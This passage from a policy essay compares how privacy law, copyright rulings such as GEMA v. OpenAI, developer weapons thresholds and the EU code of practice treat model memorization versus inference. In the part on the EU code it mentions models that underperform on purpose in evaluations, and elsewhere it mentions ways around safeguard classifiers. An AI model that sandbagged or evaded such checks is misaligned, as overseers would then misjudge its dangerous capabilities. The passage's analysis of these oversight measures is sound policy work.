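Current law gives people more control over the data that goes into an inference than over the inference itself. In *Nowak* and an earlier case, the Court indicated that data protection law isn't meant to ensure good decisions about people. In response, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposed a new right covering hard-to-verify inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, when an organization uses them for important decisions.

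Suppose a landlord uses a model to estimate applicants' incomes from their social media posts. Under the proposal, the landlord would have to explain in advance why the posts are an acceptable basis for the estimate, why the estimate is relevant to renting a flat, and how accurate the method is. An applicant could then challenge the result. The landlord would struggle to show that the method is accurate, because GPT-4 often misjudged incomes in Staab and colleagues' tests.

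The proposal suits organizations that decide beforehand what they want to infer. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because no company could justify in advance the conclusions a chatbot may reach without being asked, as in Ko and colleagues' tests.

California's privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities or similar traits. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even when the business generated them internally from public sources. But the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it offers little protection against inferences.

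California law generally excludes information that is already public, so it may not cover the plumber's advertised number, but it may cover a profile inferred from the plumber's public posts. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. California and the EU both accept that a model may contain personal data, but they treat public facts differently.

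Neither law does much to restrict a curious stranger. California's law applies to businesses, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. Someone who publishes what they found would probably lose the GDPR exemption.

### A court finds copies in the weights

The clearest legal effect of memorization has been in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that storing the lyrics as probability values made no difference to the court, because the text could still be retrieved.

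The court inferred what the weights contained from the models' outputs, much as researchers do in an extraction test. According to PwC's *LG München*, it compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

EU law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, which uses software to find patterns in them. The Munich court held that this exception covers copies made for analysis, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. On this reasoning, a model that had learned how songs rhyme without retaining the lyrics would not have infringed in the same way. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also found the company liable for damages, in an amount to be set later.

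OpenAI appealed the ruling to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). On 31 July 2026, the same chamber that ruled against OpenAI also ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the order included a ban on storing six works as parameters inside the model. That judgment isn't final either, as GEMA's own lawyers at Raue (2026) acknowledge. Since both rulings come from the same chamber, the second adds little independent support to the first.

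The Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon. In its first case on generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (CJEU press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

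The current dispute is about retrieval, in which Gemini looks up news articles and uses them to answer questions. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports Szpunar's view that a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article. In Szpunar's view, it can still infringe the publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

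The publisher's example shows how hard it can be to tell where an answer came from. A user asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo reports that the answer gave the exact dimensions of a special pool, which the article never mentioned. Szpunar thought the answer probably didn't infringe.

Copyright law protects wording rather than facts, so it is a poor guide to danger. A publisher might be able to object if a model recited a hazardous procedure from one of the publisher's textbooks, but not if the model explained it in its own words. The Munich ruling is more relevant to privacy, because the court was willing to disregard the form in which a model stores information. The EDPB similarly accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

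### Company thresholds for weapons

The most specific rules on hazardous knowledge are ones that developers have written for themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, which it substantially revised in April 2025.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
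|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons** | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats |
| **Novel weapons** | Can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
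| **Full automation** | No separate threshold for these weapons | Can complete the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement, which counts as seriously as the novel threshold |

For novel weapons, OpenAI asks what an expert could do with the model, whereas Anthropic asks whether a team without the right expert could use it to develop one. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. To count, the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

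Both companies measure a model's uplift against a fixed past baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel threshold is measured against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A new model's uplift therefore can't look small just because today's search engines include AI.

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its current protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls. For novel weapons, it would apply equal or stronger protections to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them.

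Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the threshold for known threats needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the threshold for novel threats or full automation also needs them during development.

At the novel threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers couldn't misuse the model or steal its weights. That would probably require security at around the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, and its policy is voluntary.

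Nearly all of these protections limit who can use a model, what it will answer and who could steal it. They work the same way whether the model recalled a dangerous answer or inferred it. Anthropic doesn't list data filtering among the protections for either threshold.

### Novel does not mean inferred

A model may need inference as well as recall to help with a known weapon, so inference isn't needed only for novel ones. For a harmless example, suppose a small company wants to revive a discontinued photographic film. A model might recall the formula from an old patent, but most of the useful help is inferring from the company's equipment, materials and notes why the first batch came out foggy.

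Now suppose the company wants a film unlike any before it. The answer might be an obvious combination of two existing formulas, and the hard part could be knowing that an obscure journal published one of them decades ago. The model would mainly contribute recall, even though the product is new. The specialists Anthropic worries a model could replace are valuable partly because they remember details like this.

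Filtering training data can also change how a model reaches a dangerous capability without changing which threshold applies. If a developer removes a known procedure from the data and the model works it out again, the model has used reasoning, but the weapon is no more novel than before. A developer that treated the threshold for known weapons as a limit on recall might filter its data and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The laboratory trial with novices also suggests that help with a known procedure can involve more than recall, since many of them failed because they chose the wrong materials for a published type of experiment.

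### Public information and the EU code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with weapons. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

This exclusion resembles the argument that repeating public information adds little uplift, but it doesn't separate recall from inference. A model may infer something that is on a public website, or recall something from a private document. If a model combines facts from 30 papers into one plan, the plan probably isn't public in a "substantially similar form", even though each fact is public. Anthropic uses its own plain-language meaning of catastrophic risk and deals with SB 53's definition separately.

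The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of its commitments mainly concern recall. Developers who sign the transparency chapter agree to document how they obtained and selected their training data and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. Those who sign the copyright chapter agree to take proportionate steps to keep their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content.

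The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories assess four main risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and define levels of risk by what a model can do. They can use question sets, practical tasks and uplift studies. They must draw out a model's abilities well enough to avoid underestimating them, and guard against models that underperform on purpose.

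That chapter gives filtering training data as one example of a possible safeguard, alongside output filters, refusals and limits on access. Developers can choose among them, and the code doesn't set separate risk levels for recalled and inferred knowledge. In effect, developers have to describe their data and test their models, but not work out how the two are connected.

### Should a threshold ignore the source?

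One argument for ignoring whether a dangerous capability comes from memorization or reasoning is that a recalled recipe harms victims as much as an inferred one. A threshold based on the source would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely run the tests that best reveal it. A developer facing an expensive safeguard would have an incentive to argue that its model was only repeating public text. An attacker could also combine recall, inference and retrieval in one conversation.

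A regulator who knows only that a model crossed a capability threshold can't tell whether the developer's response will work, because filtering the next model's training data helps mainly against recall. Knowing whether a capability comes from memorization or reasoning also helps predict what later models will be able to do. A model trained without certain documents may lose an ability that depended on them, while an ability based on general reasoning will probably grow as models improve.

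Requiring every developer to report whether a dangerous capability comes from memorization or reasoning would have drawbacks. Training a second version of a leading model on filtered data could take months, and smaller companies couldn't afford it. Attackers might also learn from a public report which documents matter most. And a regulator might treat a figure such as "70% recall" as precise when the tests support only a rough judgement.

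These objections apply mainly to a requirement that all developers report publicly, and less to one that only some developers report to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. A developer that says its model is safe because it filtered or unlearned hazardous material is already making a claim about where the capability comes from, and should have to support that claim. A developer that plans to release its weights should also have to provide evidence about the source, because it can't add monitoring afterwards. A company that keeps its weights private and relies on access controls has less to prove, and could start with evidence that is easier to gather, such as closed-book and open-book scores and results on altered questions.

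Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes its models' capabilities and how well its safeguards work. The company could also say there whether a dangerous capability likely comes from memorization or reasoning, and redact the details for public safety, without changing either threshold.
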